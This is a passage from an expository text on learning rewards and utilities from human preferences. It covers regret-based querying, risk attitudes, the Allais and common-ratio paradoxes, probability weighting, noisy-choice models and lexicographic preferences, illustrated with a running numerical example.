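When many rewards are unknown, the method also has to choose which one to ask about. The simplest rule picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. A better rule multiplies the width of each range by how often the corresponding state and action occur under the recommended policy, or under the rival policy against which it has the most regret. The method then doesn't ask about a reward that neither policy ever earns, even if its range is wide.

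Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and therefore 50 rewards. With the better rule, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The ranges still had 68% of their original total length at the end, so most of the reward function remained unknown. A larger problem, assigning computing resources to two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered only 12% of them.

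These counts come from simulated respondents, who never get tired or make mistakes. The method also assumes that a person can judge the reward of one step without thinking about where it leads. Regan and Boutilier recognize that people may confuse a step's reward with the value of what follows, and leave the problem for later work. Anticipation caused the same difficulty for fragments.

### Disliking risk without breaking the axioms

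A learner may misinterpret answers even from a person who obeys every axiom. An earlier section described a person whose utility is the square root of the return. The standard gamble puts the safe trajectory at 0.63 for her instead of 0.4, so a learner that assumes she maximizes expected return infers a reward of 6.3 for leaving m.

6.3 is the right number for choosing among lotteries over these three trajectories. At even odds, it makes the learner play safe, as she would. We can call 6.3 a distortion only if we can measure the return independently, such as with money or the repeated rounds from the section on single trajectories.

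Problems arise when several prizes follow one another. Suppose the problem repeats once, and prizes in the second round count 0.81 times as much, so that playing safe adds 2.92 to the return and winning adds 7.29. If she lost the first round, playing safe has a utility of 1.71 and gambling an expected utility of 1.35, so she plays safe. If she won the first round, she already has 9. Playing safe then has a utility of 3.45 and gambling an expected utility of 3.52, so she gambles. Her preference between the same two continuations depends on what has already happened, which violates memorylessness. No sum of rewards for single transitions fits her choices unless the state also records her winnings.

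In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) model an expert who maximizes the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward over a fixed number of steps and U is an increasing utility function. The expert is risk-neutral if U is linear and risk-averse if U is concave, like the square root. They assume that the learner already knows the reward and must learn only U. Learning both from the same behaviour is the more interesting problem, as they say, but they leave it open.

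Behaviour in one environment reveals little about U. If someone plays safe at even odds in the running example, we learn only that U(3.6) is at least half of U(9), which is true of the square root and many other curves. Lazzati and Metelli construct pairs of utilities that explain the same behaviour but share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities change, and other pairs that share none once the rewards change. Copying the expert's attitude to risk is unreliable even in the original environment, because a policy can be almost optimal under one compatible utility and clearly worse than optimal under another.

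They also prove that only one utility fits if we know all the expert's deterministic optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states, actions and number of steps. The result needs at least three states, two actions and two steps. The running example suggests why it holds. Changing the odds of the gamble turns an ordinary decision between two actions into a standard gamble, and the odds at which she switches give U(3.6) as a fraction of U(9). By changing the rewards, we can repeat the measurement at other returns.

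To see whether people behave like this, Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 members of their laboratory a complete description of a five-step game with money as the reward. The participants said what they would do in each state at each step, depending on how much they had won so far. Ten of the 15 let past winnings affect some of their choices, which a reward that depends only on the current state, step and action can't explain. But the sample was small, and the participants only described their choices. Someone might also gamble more freely with money she has just won because it doesn't yet feel like her own, and a utility over total return may not describe her choices.

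### Choices that no utility fits

Other answers fit no utility function at all. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known examples in 1953. Many people would rather have 100 million francs for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that

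0.11 × u(100 million) > 0.10 × u(500 million),

and the second implies the opposite.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a simpler example in 1979. People tend to choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every chance of a prize divided by four, which amounts to mixing both options with the same 75% chance of nothing. Under independence, this mixing should not change which option a person prefers. Economists call this pattern, which Allais had also described, the common-ratio effect.

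A common explanation is that people respond to a probability p as if it were some other number w(p). In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this curve to choices between gains:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with δ = 0.61.

The curve raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so 5% counts as 13% and 80% counts as 61%. It reproduces the common-ratio effect even if a person values money in proportion to its amount. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth $2,430 to them, less than a certain $3,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $1,043, more than the $872 for a 25% chance of $3,000.

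Suppose someone in the running example values trajectories by their return but weights probabilities with this curve. She is indifferent between playing safe and the lottery when w(p) × 9 = 3.6, so w(p) is 0.4 and p is about 0.46. The experimenter concludes that leaving m is worth 4.6 instead of 4. The error is small here because the curve's weights are close to the true probabilities in this region. A trajectory 10% of the way from losing to winning would be estimated at 3%, and one at 80% would be estimated at 95%.

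The result also depends on how the experimenter asks. He could offer a choice between a 25% chance of the safe trajectory and a smaller chance q of winning, with a loss otherwise in both cases. For someone who obeys the axioms, q/0.25 is again 0.4 at indifference. The person with the weighting curve is indifferent at a q of about 0.039, so a learner would infer that the safe trajectory is only 16% of the way from losing to winning. If the actual chance of winning is 20%, a learner that relies on this answer gambles, while one that relies on the sure-thing question plays safe. Both answers are error-free, so asking either question more often wouldn't bring them closer together.

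### How common the violations are

The largest recent test is *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), in which Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The original paper drew 13 contrasts between answers, covering effects such as the attraction of certainty and the overweighting of small probabilities. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, as did 94% of the individual questions, though some effects were weaker.

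Replicating the original questions doesn't show how often the effects appear with other questions. For *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of choices. They found the effect in 59.4% of the designs, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse in 10.5%. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), they surveyed 81 designs based on Allais's other example. The paradox appeared in 46.9% of these and reversed in 19.8%, and they call it "fragile".

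The common-ratio effect depends heavily on the details of the question. It is more likely when the experimenter divides the probabilities by a large number, when the smaller prize is close to the larger one, and when the prizes are large but hypothetical. It is less likely when the lotteries are described as frequencies or as two-stage gambles. In an experiment by Leland and co-authors that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 54 of 137 people showed the effect when the lotteries were described with simple probabilities, but only 11 of 137 did when the same lotteries were described as frequencies.

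Some of the recorded violations may be mistakes. Suppose a person's preferences obey the axioms, but she chooses with Boltzmann noise, with β = 2. Offered the safe trajectory, worth 3.6, or a 30% chance of winning, worth 2.7, she takes the safe one 86% of the time. If we divide both chances by four, the values fall to 0.9 and 0.675, and she takes the safer option only 61% of the time, because the same noise now acts on a smaller difference in value. She therefore shows the common-ratio pattern in 33% of cases and its reverse in 9%. An experimenter who counts the two patterns would conclude that she violates independence.

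McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. Participants stated the prize that would make a sure payment as good as a lottery, and did the same for the scaled-down version. Noise shouldn't make these two amounts differ systematically. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference.

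Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) replied in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, proving that, under common models of noise, comparing average stated amounts is itself biased unless people are neutral to risk. They propose counting a violation only when the majority choice changes, for example when people choose the sure payment more than half the time but its scaled-down version less than half the time. The choices of the noisy person above don't count as a violation under this test, since 86% and 61% are both above half. Across the 143 designs, the stricter test still finds the common-ratio effect in 41% and the reverse in 7%. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, it finds each in 10%, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute to the choice of prizes and probabilities. Most earlier experimenters had worked in a narrow range where the effect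 is strong.

So noise explains part of the record but probably not all of it. An experimenter measuring rewards can partly control the rest by stating probabilities as frequencies and avoiding very small ones. Playing the gamble many times also helps, though less than earlier studies suggested. In seven studies with 2,391 participants, repeated play reduced common-ratio effects but did not eliminate them (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016, *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*).

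### Correcting for probability weighting

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a way around the weighting curve in 1996, called the tradeoff method. The experimenter uses the same event in every question, say a coin toss, and varies the prizes. He fixes two prizes for tails, one slightly better than the other. He then looks for a prize x₁ for heads such that "x₁ on heads and the worse prize on tails" is as good to her as "x₀ on heads and the better prize on tails". Next he starts from x₁ and finds x₂ in the same way. If heads has weight w and tails has weight 1 − w, then

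w[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)[u(better) − u(worse)] = w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)],

so the steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are equal in utility. The weight cancels, provided the prize on heads is always the better one (or always the worse one). The experimenter doesn't need to know the weight, or even the probability.

In the running example, he could construct a series of equal steps from losing to winning. If the safe trajectory is four steps above losing and winning is ten steps above it, then the safe trajectory is 40% of the way from losing to winning, whatever weights she uses. But the method needs prizes that he can adjust finely, such as money, and he can't do that with a fixed list of trajectories. Each answer also becomes the starting point for the next question, so one mistake affects every later step.

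Another approach is to estimate a weighting curve along with the rewards. One indifference point can't separate the two, since 0.46 might mean a reward of 4 with the curve or 4.6 without it. The scaled-down question distinguishes these cases, because a person with no curve would be indifferent at a q of 0.115 instead of 0.039. With enough questions at different probabilities, the experimenter can estimate both, but he needs to do so for each person. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) fitted a model of three types of people to choices designed to provoke Allais's paradoxes, and only 38% of their subjects belonged to the type whose choices depended mainly on probability weighting. If we applied the 1992 curve to someone who reports 0.46 and has no curve, we would wrongly lower the estimated reward from 4.6 to 4.

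A different reply is that the axioms are rules for how people ought to choose, so violations are mistakes and a program that acts for someone should correct them. In the running example, when the chance of winning is 45%, the person with the weighting curve would play safe, because leaving m is worth 4 and she values the gamble at w(0.45) × 9 = 3.56. A program that has corrected for her curve would value the gamble at 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 and take it on her behalf.

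The best argument for correcting her is that the violations depend so much on wording. If she changes her mind when the same lottery is stated as a frequency, she can hardly be attached to her original answer. The clearest example is the two-stage description: "With a 75% chance you lose now. Otherwise you choose between the safe trajectory and a chance of winning." Once she has survived the first stage, she faces the sure-thing question again, and it would be odd to answer it differently because of a loss that didn't happen. But some people understand this argument and still want certainty when they can have it, and Allais thought that such preferences were reasonable. Correcting these people replaces what they want with what they should want according to a theory, and we can't tell from their choices whether the theory is right. At the least, the program could show her the conflict and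 ask which answer she stands by.

### Learning a utility from noisy choices

People also contradict themselves when they face exactly the same question twice. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their choice between two lotteries only about 75–85% of the time. In their model, the person computes the expected utility of each lottery, adds a random error to each, and picks the higher total. With errors from a Gumbel distribution, the log-odds of choosing lottery M over lottery N are

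(E[u(M)] − E[u(N)]) / σ.

This is the Boltzmann comparison applied to lotteries, with 1/σ in place of β. Chen and Liu estimate u and σ together by finding the pair that makes the observed choices most likely. They set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and of the best to 1. They also require u to increase, to flatten out as outcomes improve (meaning the person avoids risk), and never to rise too steeply.

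There are infinitely many such functions, but the data depend only on the utilities of the prizes that occur in the questions. Chen and Liu show that a function made of straight lines between those prizes fits the answers as well as any other, and that finding the best one is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The estimate at those prizes is unique if some utility function explains the answers better than pure chance and, for N prizes, there are N − 1 questions whose differences in probability aren't linear combinations of one another.

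With the three prizes of the running example, two questions are enough to find the ratio u(safe)/u(win). Suppose the person chooses the safe trajectory in 45.5% of trials when the alternative is an even chance of winning, and in 63.2% when it is a 10% chance. The log-odds are −0.18 and 0.54. Writing a for u(safe)/σ and g for u(win)/σ, we have a − 0.5g = −0.18 and a − 0.1g = 0.54, so g = 1.8, a = 0.72, and the ratio is 0.4. The experimenter expects some wrong answers here and uses their rate to estimate the ratio, whereas a single wrong answer in the halving procedure led him permanently to 0.5.

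Chen and Liu also derive bounds on the error of the estimate for a finite number of answers. The error over the whole curve depends in part on the largest gap between neighbouring prizes, so it helps to spread the prizes evenly. In their experiments with a simulated investor, estimation worked better with the assumptions about the shape of u than from the choices alone, but these experiments can't show whether people make errors of this kind. The assumption that utility flattens out also requires outcomes measured on a numerical scale, such as money. For trajectories without such a scale, the experimenter can use the same program without the assumptions about shape, but the estimate then relies more on the data.

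Echenique and Tserenjigmid have doubts about this family of models. If the error attaches to each lottery as a whole, a person may often choose a 40% chance of winning over a 41% chance of the same prize, which hardly anyone would do on purpose. They favour a model in which a person's utilities vary from one occasion to the next, but she obeys the axioms perfectly each time. Under this model, dividing all chances by four doesn't change how often she chooses each option. In the question with a 10% chance of winning, she would still take the safer option 63% of the time after scaling, while the additive model predicts 53%. The experimenter can therefore check which model fits her choices before turning their frequencies into rewards.

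### When no odds are good enough

A standard gamble can measure an outcome's utility only if some probability makes the person indifferent, and the continuity axiom guarantees that such a probability exists. Someone who puts safety before everything else violates this axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an outcome so bad that such a person prefers any lottery that excludes it to any lottery with even the smallest chance of it.

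Suppose the example also includes a trajectory in which somebody dies. The experimenter offers her a choice between the safe trajectory and a lottery that gives the winning trajectory with probability p and the fatal one otherwise. She refuses the lottery at every p below 1, even 0.99, but accepts it at p = 1 because she prefers winning to playing safe. Her preference switches without passing through indifference. A reward function with a single number per transition can't reproduce this, because however low we set the value of the death, a small enough chance of it would be worth taking.

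Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of one. We compare two lotteries by their first numbers, and look at the next ones only if the first are equal. This order is called lexicographic. For the person in the example, the first number would be the chance that nobody dies, and the second would be the ordinary expected return. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. If the preferences are also memoryless, each event has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount.

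The data determine the numbers less precisely than before. We can multiply each number by its own positive constant without changing her preferences. We can also add any multiple of the first number to the second, because the second matters only when the first numbers are equal. Her choices between lotteries with no risk of death still identify the 0.4.

No finite set of answers can prove that someone has such preferences. If she refuses ten lotteries in a row, the last at p = 1023/1024, a return of about −5,521 or lower for the death explains every refusal. Her behaviour outside the experiment may also count against a strict priority, since a person who drives across town for a small saving accepts a tiny risk of killing someone. A program with a strict priority would ignore the prizes in any environment where every action carries a slightly different risk, because the first number would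 settle every choice. For most purposes, a very low reward for the death probably describes the person better, but the experimenter has to choose its value, and the refusals give him only an upper limit.

### Describing a long trajectory

All these experiments used prizes that can be described in one line, such as a sum of money. A trajectory may run for hundreds of steps, and a lottery over trajectories is even harder to describe. If each step has two possible outcomes, a policy that acts for 20 steps produces a lottery over more than a million trajectories. Nobody can read a list of them all, and a person who gets only a summary will fill in the missing details from her own expectations.

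Each standard gamble question is manageable because it involves only three trajectories and one probability, but the method takes many questions. In the problem with 100 states, choices between lotteries identify 692 numbers. At ten questions per number, that is 6,920 answers, or about 58 hours at 30 seconds an answer. Regan and Boutilier's results suggest that a good stopping rule could remove most of these questions when the aim is a policy for one environment. However, the rule leaves unmeasured the rewards that don't affect that policy, and those rewards may matter once the odds change.

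Regan and Boutilier also discuss asking people to compare policies or trajectories. Both comparisons separate the value of a step from the value of what follows, but comparing policies demands a lot of the person, and trajectories may give her too much irrelevant detail. They suggest summarizing a trajectory by counting the events that matter, such as "three deliveries on time, one late, no breakages", or summarizing a policy by its expected counts. A person could answer a standard gamble about such summaries fairly quickly. However, the experimenter has to decide in advance which events matter, and her answers can't reveal a reward for anything he has left out.
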